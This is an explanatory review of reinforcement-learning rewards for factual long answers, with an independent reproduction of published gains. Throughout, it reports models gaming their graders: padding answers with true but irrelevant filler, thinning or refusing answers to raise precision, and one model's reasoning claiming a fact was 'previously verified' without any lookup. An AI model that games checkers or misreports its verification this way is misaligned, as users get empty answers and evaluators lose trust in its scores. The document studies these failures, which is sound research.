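Online training avoids stale answers because the policy learns from what it has just written. Chen and colleagues at Meta published *Learning to Reason for Factuality* in August 2025, revised it in July 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering and had turned out to be less reliable on facts. Across six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had neglected factuality.

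They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model without such reasoning, and had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions, such as how a credit card's interest is calculated. For 3,000 of these questions, the small model wrote ten answers each, following two worked examples, and was then trained to imitate the most precise of the ten. The worked examples demonstrate recalling facts, rechecking dates and leaving out doubtful details. In one, the reasoning leaves open whether two or six strikers died and ends with a plan to mention "multiple casualties". The model had therefore been shown omission and vagueness as ways to handle doubt before reinforcement learning began.

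GRPO then ran on the other 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. With F supported claims out of T, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0),

or −1 if the output doesn't consist of reasoning followed by an answer in the required layout. The checker reads only the answer. The judge is the untrained Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and then picks the better of the two. This made a separate set of reference answers unnecessary.

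The checker ran on 32 H100 GPUs to bring its time under five seconds per answer. Training the policy and generating its answers used another 40.

The benchmarks were LongFact, three further sets of factual questions called FAVA, AlpacaFact and Factory-Hard, biographies, and the hardest prompts from FactBench. The averages over all six were:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
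| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Here the win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to those of the untrained Llama. Chen and colleagues report 23.1 points more precision and 23% more detail for the GRPO model, with no loss of helpfulness. (The untrained model's results on the six benchmarks actually average 24.1 supported claims, which would make the gain in detail 20%.)

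The gain in detail varied by benchmark. The number of supported claims rose only from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact and from 30.7 to 30.8 on FAVA. The largest rise was on Factory-Hard, a set of prompts chosen because leading models do badly on them. The trained model's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 22.3% and 10.9 on the same prompts. Training on 4,000 other questions is very unlikely to have given an 8-billion-parameter model more knowledge of these subjects than DeepSeek-V3 has. More likely, it learned which statements are safe to make about an unfamiliar subject. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the untrained model; the trained model's win rate was 47.1%.

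Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both the improvement from training and its limits. The untrained model names a founder and an exact founding day in 1738, claims over 170,000 emergency visits a year, and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model dates the founding to 1736, as an almshouse, and calls the emergency department one of the city's busiest without giving a number. Its answer is plainly better, but it gives both the founding year and the address twice and adds that the hospital has adapted "to the needs of the city". In its reasoning before the answer, the trained model also describes the address as previously verified, although it had no means of looking anything up.

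### One term of the reward at a time

Chen and colleagues trained more versions without parts of the reward. The figures are again averages over the six benchmarks, and the main model is the one rewarded for precision and relevance.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
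| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims in this table from 23.5 to 30.0, although Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward teaches a model to write short, thin answers. The increase was 70% relative to the imitation model, where GRPO began. The total number of claims was only 12% lower than the untrained model's. The smoothing in F/(T+1) can't explain much of this, because adding 1 to a total of 40 claims barely changes the ratio. A better explanation is that the model made true but undemanding statements, which raise precision. The fall in the win rate to 43.5% is consistent with this, and Chen and colleagues likewise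 attribute the fall to facts that were less relevant to the question.

Adding the detail term improved both factual measures, making this the best model in the table by the checker's scores alone, but it lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less pertinent.

It is harder to say how much of that the detail term caused. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. The table gives one result per setting and doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, so part of the difference could be chance. But the same weight also raised detail when the relevance term was present, from 29.0 to 32.8, and a weight ten times larger raised it to 44.2.

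The early answer about Leon Wildes, which mostly discussed immigration law, is an extreme case of the same problem. It earned reward from both factual terms because neither depends on the question. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and score very well on both.

Adding relevance to the reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. The improvement is real but somewhat circular, because the policy was both trained and evaluated on whether a judge preferred its answer to the untrained Llama's. Using different models as judges rules out the crudest kind of overfitting, but both judges could still favor the same style.

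The main model uses only two of the reward's three terms. It sets λ, the weight on the detail term, to zero, so its 23% gain in detail came without any explicit reward for detail. With all three terms, the trade-off between detail and GPT-4o's preference depends on λ. At 0.01, GPT-4o still rated the model slightly above the untrained one, but at 0.1 it rated the model below, even though the model made 88% more supported claims.

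Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision, with no judge of relevance, so DPO's win rate of 37.8% in the table can't be attributed to offline training alone. GRPO trained on precision alone is a fairer comparison, with a win rate of 43.5%. DPO trailed the main model by 16.6 points, of which about 6 came with the move to online training and 11 with the relevance term. Precision differed by no more than two points among the three models. DPO on pairs chosen for both precision and relevance might have closed much of the gap, as the mixed pairs did in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

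### A checklist in place of live search

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2025 paper from Baidu, does the searching before training starts. The starting model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims extracted from the answers against a local copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. A small truthfulness model, trained on both the supported and refuted claims, estimates from a claim's wording alone how likely it is to be true.

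During training, a grader compares the answer with the checklist. Suppose that the list for Clara Voss has ten facts, and that an answer agrees with six, contradicts one and omits three. Recall is 6/10 = 0.6, and precision on the checklist is 6/(6 + 1) ≈ 0.86. If the truthfulness model gives the answer's claims an average of 0.7, the factual reward with the preferred weights is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.71.

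Smaller terms reward general quality and the right layout and penalize excessive length. The length penalty matters because the truthfulness score is an average, which filler can raise. If an answer has twelve claims averaging 0.7, adding twenty filler claims at 0.99 would raise the average to 0.88 and the reward by 0.09.

Scoring an answer this way takes about 2 seconds and no searches, compared with 11 seconds and 33 searches for a parallel version of VeriScore. The preparation takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse its results in later runs.

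The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The results below show the effect of removing parts of the reward when training the 14-billion-parameter model directly from its base version. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. The win rate is measured against the base model on LongFact.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall / precision | LongFact recall / precision | Win rate |
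|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 66.1% / 43.5% | 61.4% / 68.5% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 53.2% / 47.3% | 63.4% / 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% / 42.4% | 72.9% / 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% / 72.4% | 63.3% / 79.3% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 68.1% / 55.2% | 77.6% / 70.4% | 94.6% |

In the Baidu runs, precision-like rewards produced the thin answers that Chen and colleagues warn about, at least on LongWiki, where the truthfulness reward nearly halved recall. On LongFact, the same model's recall rose slightly. Whether a model drops facts or adds safe ones seems to depend on the questions and on the rest of the reward, which in the Baidu runs, unlike Chen and colleagues', included a length penalty.

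With the checklist alone, the model won 95% of comparisons on LongFact even though its precision was slightly below the base model's, so the judge evidently weighted coverage much more heavily than errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, extra detail lowered the win rate. The two results are compatible if judges favor relevant detail and mark down irrelevant detail, because the checklist's facts are relevant: they came up when the model answered the same question.

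A simpler reward came close to the full method. Both were tested on a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. GRPO with FActScore plus the number of claims as the reward reached an F1 of 0.685 on LongFact and 0.247 on Factory. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports 0.692 and 0.242 for its own reward. The full method had a larger advantage on LongWiki (0.651 against 0.610) and in win rates. Much of the gain over a plain FActScore reward may therefore come from rewarding coverage in some form, and the checklist's clearest benefit is its lower cost.

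The method also limits the policy to what the starting model can already express. A fact that never appears in eight samples can't be added to the checklist, and the truthfulness model may penalize it. The Baidu researchers accept this because they wanted the model to report what it knows rather than learn new facts.

### Model size and human checks

Apart from the 70-billion-parameter Llama in *FLAME*, all the trained models had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and the online experiments used models with at least 7 billion. The newest starting model, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, dates from early 2025. A much larger model makes fewer errors to begin with, so the same reward might improve it less. It might also be better at finding what the checker overlooks. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

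In most of these experiments, the same kind of checker supplied both the training signal and the final score. Chen and colleagues trained with Llama-3.3-70B as the extractor and verifier and evaluated with VeriScore's original, smaller models. Using different models guards against the quirks of one verifier, but both versions extract claims in the same way, weigh them equally and don't take the question into account, so padding that raises one score will usually raise the other. Chen and colleagues also tried having a model judge the reasoning itself, with less success. Llama-3.1-70B rated the reasoning's helpfulness 9 out of 10 for the vast majority of questions and 8 for the rest, and they left these scores out of the main results.

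Only Tian and colleagues asked people to check the facts, for 25 answers from each of the two Llama 1 models they compared.

| Answers | Judge | Imitation only | DPO, ranked by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical | People | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

For biographies, human raters found as large a gain as FActScore did. For medical answers, they found a gain of 17.6 points, about a third less than FActScore's 27.2. The sample is small, and the raters counted errors against a Wikipedia article, so their counts wouldn't show whether the answers had become vaguer or less relevant.

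Chen and colleagues did no human validation because of the cost. The FActScore annotations cost $4 per answer. At that rate, checking 100 answers from the untrained model and 100 from the trained one would cost around $800, which is modest for a project that ran on 72 GPUs. The check would be worthwhile, particularly since Amatya and colleagues later could not reproduce some of the published gains in this field.

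## Experiments that change how the claim checks are combined

In most of the experiments so far, the evaluator split each answer into claims, checked all of them and used some average of the results as the reward. Any of these steps might have caused the gains or the padding, and later experiments dropped or replaced them.

### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses an all-or-nothing reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, that grades the whole answer at once instead of extracting claims. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues took real chatbot requests that call for facts and stored up to ten web pages for each. During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored passages closest to the policy's answer. The grader, Qwen3-32B, then reads the request, answer and passages once and checks for any contradiction.

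This made checking two to four times faster than with VeriScore, depending on answer length. The grader also reads much less evidence. It gets eight 512-token passages for the entire answer, whereas the VeriScore pipeline in the same experiments retrieved four 256-token passages for every claim. For an answer with 30 claims, that is about 4,000 tokens instead of 31,000.

The results for Qwen3-8B are below. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims that the evidence doesn't support. WildHallucinations has questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures the length-adjusted win rate on general requests.

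| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average of the two | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| DPO, ranked by VeriScore | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, rating of overall quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues give two starting figures for long answers, 76.2% for biographies alone and 61.9% for the average. Their headline cut of 39.3% is measured from the average. The distinction matters for the comparison with VeriScore, which the all-or-nothing reward beat by almost 6 points on biographies but only 0.3 points on WildHallucinations.

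The two rewards differed more in their effect on general quality. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% in relative terms under the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% under VeriScore. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the score fell by only 8% under VeriScore, but the average hallucination rate was 46.9%, compared with 37.7% under the all-or-nothing reward.

The all-or-nothing model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time when allowed to. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer, its accuracy stayed at about 20%, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer correctly.

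Chen, Asai and colleagues also compared answers side by side and found that the VeriScore model had exploited its reward by adding correct but irrelevant information and by replacing informative details with high-level statements that were trivially true. In their example, the all-or-nothing model gives structured, detailed guidance, while the VeriScore model stays general. A rating of overall quality had the opposite weakness of giving little weight to factual accuracy. Correcting the factual error in one answer raised its rating by only 0.1.

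The final evaluation should, if anything, have favoured the VeriScore reward, because both used the same prompts to extract and verify claims, though with different models. But two differences make the comparison less fair to VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no relevance term in that reward, and a relevance term restored the win rate in the experiments of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps because general quality was suffering, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000.

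### Claims without partial credit

The all-or-nothing reward differs from VeriScore in three ways: it doesn't split the answer, it gives no partial credit, and it forgives claims that the evidence doesn't address. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three intermediate rewards:

| Reward | Splits the answer? | Score | What lowers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | yes | share of claims | unsupported claims | general or irrelevant statements |
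| VeriScore with a cut-off | yes | 0 or 1, cut at 0.5 | unsupported claims | still sensitive to style, lower quality |
| Contradictions only | yes | share of claims | contradicted claims | correct but less relevant statements |
| Factuality rating | no | 0 to 10 | contradictions | styles that the grader overrates |
| All-or-nothing | no | 0 or 1 | contradictions | quality largely kept |

The factuality rating came from the same grader reading the same whole answer, and the policy still exploited it, so dropping claim extraction does not by itself prevent exploitation. The 0.5 cut-off is a weak test of all-or-nothing scoring because an answer with four false claims out of ten still gets full marks. Padding can also get a failing answer past the cut-off. An answer with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding three supported filler claims raises its score to 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

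A stricter combination, with a full reward only if every part of the answer passes, comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checks each part against a reference text, and a part that the text doesn't mention counts as a failure. (They describe the parts as atomic claims, but their grading prompt splits the answer into sentences. For this reward the difference hardly matters, since one false claim sinks the answer either way.)

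To discourage thin answers, the reward includes a penalty for low information density:

r = c − 0.2f − 0.2d,

where c is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise, f is 1 for garbled or repetitive text, and d is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 0 for a rich one. An error-free rich answer earns 1 and an error-free bare one 0.8. Adding detail to a bare answer therefore pays only if it lowers the chance of a clean verdict by less than 20 percentage points.

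That wasn't enough to stop answers from shrinking. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last two columns are the number of claims multiplied by the share supported. Facts Grounding questions are about a supplied document.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
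| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

This looks like a clear improvement on biographies, where the untrained model was mostly wrong, but on LongFact training removed six correct claims along with two wrong ones. The all-or-nothing reward may seem to preserve detail so well in Chen, Asai and colleagues' biographies because an 8-billion-parameter model can state so few correct facts about the people in them. Where nine in ten of the model's claims are already correct, training can remove much more correct detail.

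The share of error-free biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but an answer with no claims counts as error-free, and the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of these questions. Perhaps one question in seven got an actual biography with no errors.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers from being too short. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's. It didn't raise the number of claims, possibly because the judge marked longer answers down for their errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the number in the untrained model's answers. Answers got longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three variants on all three tests.

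Wang and colleagues also replaced c with the share of supported claims and left the rest of the reward unchanged, which tests partial credit more directly than any experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Partial credit gave slightly better claim accuracy than all-or-nothing scoring, but little advantage in the share of error-free answers. So it isn't clear that all-or-nothing scoring is what makes a model more factual. It might still make answers more useful, since VeriScore did badly on usefulness, but they didn't compare the two versions on general requests.

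### Checking only the most doubtful claims

If a single false claim sinks an answer, checking the other 29 is a waste, provided that something can point to the right one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, called the critic, to do this. Let R(c) be 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. An all-or-nothing reward is the product of these values over all claims, which is the same as the smallest of them:

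R(c₁) × R(c₂) × … × R(c_T) = min R(c).

The critic looks for the claim with the smallest R, and the policy learns to write answers in which the critic can't find a false claim.

In the biography experiments, the critic and the policy start as copies of the same base model. The critic reads a biography, picks out a sentence, and states the suspect claim in it in at most eight words. A validator first confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence, since the critic could otherwise get a reward by making up a false claim. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia with FActScore's procedure. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true, and the policy gets the reverse. DPO updates both models.

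In one example, the policy writes about Amina Wadud, a scholar of Islam. The untrained critic disputes that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, the critic disputes that she led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared this with checking every claim, using the method of Tian and colleagues, and with a general reward model that does no checking. For Qwen3-8B and biographies of eight sentences, the results were:

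| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic needed 5.7 times fewer checks. In these runs it made four proposals per biography rather than one, which comes to 4,800 checks per round for ten biographies of each of 120 people. Checking every claim takes about 30 checks per biography. The count leaves out the compute needed to run and train the critic, a model as large as the policy.

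The gain in precision is less certain than the saving. Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with Qwen3-4B, and precision averaged 83.1% with the critic and 79.3% with every claim checked, with standard deviations of about 1.6 points. They did not repeat the Qwen3-8B experiment, in which the critic led by 2.2 points.

They also froze the critic to test whether it had to keep learning. With Qwen3-4B, the policy trained with the frozen critic had slightly higher precision than the one whose critic kept learning, 82.5% against 81.7%. But its biographies had only 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 for the other policy and 19.6 before any training. It had learned to avoid what the fixed critic flagged, partly by stating less, so its higher precision did not make it the better model.

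Fixing the number of sentences prevents the policy from writing shorter biographies, but it can still fill the eight sentences with safe generalities. The critic gets no reward for pointing those out, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues report no measure of the biographies' relevance or helpfulness.

### Rewarding the words at fault

Each of these rewards still gives the whole answer a single score, so an update pushes its true and false statements in the same direction. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead gave a reward at the end of each sentence or part of a sentence. They trained with PPO, in which a token gets credit only for rewards that come at or after it, so an error in the second sentence doesn't count against the third.

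The cleanest test in "Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" measured toxic language rather than facts. GPT-2 continued prompts taken from the web, and a toxicity detector scored the results. One version of the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The other rewarded each sentence for how much it lowered the toxicity of the text so far. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in where in the text the reward is given. The worst toxicity score among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also produced more fluent text than the whole-text reward.

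Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark three kinds of error in long answers based on supplied passages: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with factual errors, and missing information. They then trained a separate reward model for each kind. Annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases, preferred the ordinary ones in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. This small advantage could come as much from separating the kinds of error as from locating them. Telling annotators what to look for helped in itself. The reward model that judged only completeness agreed with human judgments on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences.

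Another experiment removed one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied from the passages. Later work with claim-level rewards had the same problem with padding.

#### Sending each verdict to its own tokens

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, bring the same idea to single claims and GRPO. GPT-4o extracts the facts from the policy's reasoning and marks the words that express each one. A verifier scores each fact from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported); call this score s. If the whole output has advantage A, the words for that fact get

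(1 − w) × A + w × s × |A|,

where the weight w reflects how far to trust the verdict. To set w, the method removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. A large change in the score suggests that the verdict rested on that evidence, so w is high.

For example, the biography of Clara Voss had an advantage of +0.63 despite its wrong birthplace. If the verifier scores the birthplace −0.8 and w is 0.9, the advantage for "Bern" is 0.1 × 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.63 ≈ −0.39, so "Bern" becomes less likely while the rest of the biography becomes more likely.

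But the verifier might give −0.8 even if the evidence never mentions her birthplace. Removing a sentence then changes nothing, so w falls to its minimum of about 0.31 and "Bern" gets +0.28. A made-up claim that no source addresses may therefore still be reinforced, though more weakly.

Xie and colleagues tested two 3-billion-parameter models on short factual questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on four tests was 23.2 after ordinary GRPO on the same questions and 25.4 with FARCA. When they averaged the verdicts within each sentence instead of assigning them to individual words, the score was 24.4, so locating the fault within the sentence added about one point.

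FARCA also raised the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 53.2 to 63.2, although the mathematics training used plain GRPO. Better credit for facts about the world seems unlikely to explain that gain, and the runs may have differed in some other way. The reward also applies to the reasoning rather than the answer, and Wang and colleagues found that checking a model's full reasoning lowered accuracy on LongFact, perhaps because the judge treated tentative steps as final claims. Nobody appears to have tested FARCA on long answers.

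### Does splitting help?

The success of the whole-answer grader is evidence against using an elaborate claim checker, but less clearly against splitting answers into claims. The grader is prompted to examine each factual claim, compare it with the search results and name any contradiction, so it may be doing much the same work as VeriScore in a single pass. RLAC and FARCA need separate claims because they look up a particular statement or penalize particular words.

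Qwen3-32B was also four times the size of the larger policy it graded, and it had relevant web pages to read. Its success is therefore little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case where splitting should matter most. Answers too long for eight passages to cover would be a harder test.

The most useful missing experiment needs only four runs, covering answers split into claims and answers graded whole, each with and without partial credit. All four would use the same grader, evidence, relevance term and number of steps, and would count only contradictions as errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran rewards close to three of the four. They did not run the fourth, which splits the answer into claims and gives a reward of 1 only if the evidence contradicts none of them.

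## An independent reproduction of the published gains

The teams that designed these rewards also tested them, usually choosing their own questions, judge and score. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction. They rebuilt FLAME, FactAlign, the online reward that Chen and colleagues developed at Meta (under the name FactGRPO), and two methods for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. They first followed each method's own set-up, then used all five to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results on four common tests.

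None of the methods' published gains were fully reproduced. On the shared tests, no method clearly beat the untrained model, except in two cases on long answers. But the reproductions were often smaller than the originals and sometimes left out important parts, so the results are stronger evidence against some methods than others.

### Each method in its own set-up

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
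|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision, compared with ordinary preference training | 42.3% → 47.9% | 51.6% → 54.2% |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100, Gemma-2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
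| FAITH, gain in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced about half of FLAME's published advantage in precision, but not its helpfulness. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model rate how well its own answers followed instructions. Less accurate ratings could by themselves have made the trained model less helpful.

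Amatya and colleagues trained FactAlign without the general preference data that the method calls for, which may explain why their result looks like a complete failure. Huang and Chen's own run without that data also ended slightly below its starting point. The model that Huang and Chen released did better, beating its starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 2.7 points, with 32.4 supported claims per answer instead of 30.5 and 12.0 unsupported ones instead of 14.7. This gain is well below the published 7.3 points, although the test used a newer version of the prompts.

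### Refusals in KnowRL

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines claim checks with a reward for the final answer. It splits the model's reasoning into atomic facts and checks each one against reference texts. The total reward is the share of facts supported, plus a reward for the right layout and a credit for answering or declining. That credit favours declining when the chance of being right is below two-thirds.

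Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The original model attempted 449 and got nine of them right, an accuracy of 2.0%. The trained model's accuracy was almost three times as high, at 5.7%, because it refused 93% of the questions and got two of the other 35 right.

Declining is sensible for a model that would otherwise be wrong 98% of the time, and teaching models to admit ignorance was one of KnowRL's aims. The open question is whether the claim checks helped. Ren and colleagues removed parts of the reward and tested the results on 300 SimpleQA questions:

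| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Layout only | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Layout and claim checks | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Layout and answer credit | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but declining costs a point | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Nearly all of the reduction in wrong answers came from the answer credit. Adding claim checks lowered the share of wrong answers by another 3 percentage points, or nine questions. But on a Chinese version of the test, adding claim checks raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

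The same reward can also produce very different models. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. Each of those runs used the higher learning rate in the released code, skipped the initial imitation stage, or did both. The fifth run followed the published description, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%.

### One-word answers from FAITH

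*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tells the model how well it knows each question. The researchers first sample six answers from the model. If at least one matches the answer key, the question counts as known, and if all six mean the same thing, the model counts as "honest". The prompt then states these results in words. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns 1 point if it is correct, plus between −2 and +2 points depending on these results. Finally, a second model with access to Wikipedia passages corrects the answers.

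In Dong and colleagues' formula as written, the knowledge state depends only on the question, so the policy earns the same points for it whatever it answers. A guess might earn the extra point for correctness and a refusal can't, so guessing never scores lower than refusing. Consistent with this, the rebuilt model refused almost no questions, although a classifier had marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown.

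When asked for biographies, the model wrote three words on average, compared with 274 before training. Amatya and colleagues found that answers had already shrunk to three words after the supervised stage, in which the model imitates short answers from question-answering datasets, and that reinforcement learning did not change their length. These measurements suggest that the supervised stage caused the shortening, although their main discussion says that FAITH's reward favours brevity.

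Biographies are not a fair test of FAITH. Amatya and colleagues include them because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general approach to factuality, but Dong and colleagues define the task as giving a short answer to a factual question. On FAITH's own datasets, the published gain over plain supervised training averages 10.0 points, of which 8.2 came from adding the knowledge state at the supervised stage, 1.2 from reinforcement learning and 0.6 from the correcting model. The reproduction left out the correcting model because its training data was unavailable at the time, and it tested only a small part of the published gain. FAITH's reward also doesn't check the claims in a long answer, so its failure on biographies provides little evidence about claim-level rewards.

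### The common tests

For the common comparison, GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite popular misconceptions. VeriScore checked the long answers, which were biographies and responses to Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for factual information. A language model also judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. The last two columns show factual precision for all claims and for the relevant ones only.

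| Model | SimpleQA: correct / wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: all / relevant | Alpaca-Fact: all / relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% / 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% / 28.3% | 61.8% / 49.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% / 29.4% | 62.1% / 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% / 28.4% | 59.8% / 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% / 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% / 23.7% | 58.2% / 47.1% |
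| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% / 30.1% | 62.4% / 47.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% / 37.2% | 10.1% / 9.7% |

The two exceptions are both for relevant claims in biographies. FAITH scored 37.2%, significantly above the untrained model's 28.3%, but this means little because its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's F1@20 rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant when K was set at 23 instead of 20.

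FactGRPO's results on short questions are worse than the small change in correct answers suggests. The untrained model declined to answer 81% of the SimpleQA questions and FactGRPO only 41%, and the share answered wrongly more than tripled. After the supervised stage alone, the model was already wrong on 53% of SimpleQA questions and right on only 23.6% of TruthfulQA questions, so reinforcement learning didn't cause these poor results. Reinforcement or preference training after the supervised stage made no significant difference to any method's results. The rewards may be weak, or these runs may have been too short for them to have much effect.

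In their test of FLAME, Amatya and colleagues also broke the method's rule that a model should learn from its own answers to factual requests. They reused answers from the much larger Llama-2-70B instead.

### Filler claims after training

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named three famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. The relevance bonus of 0.1 is too small to correct such cases.

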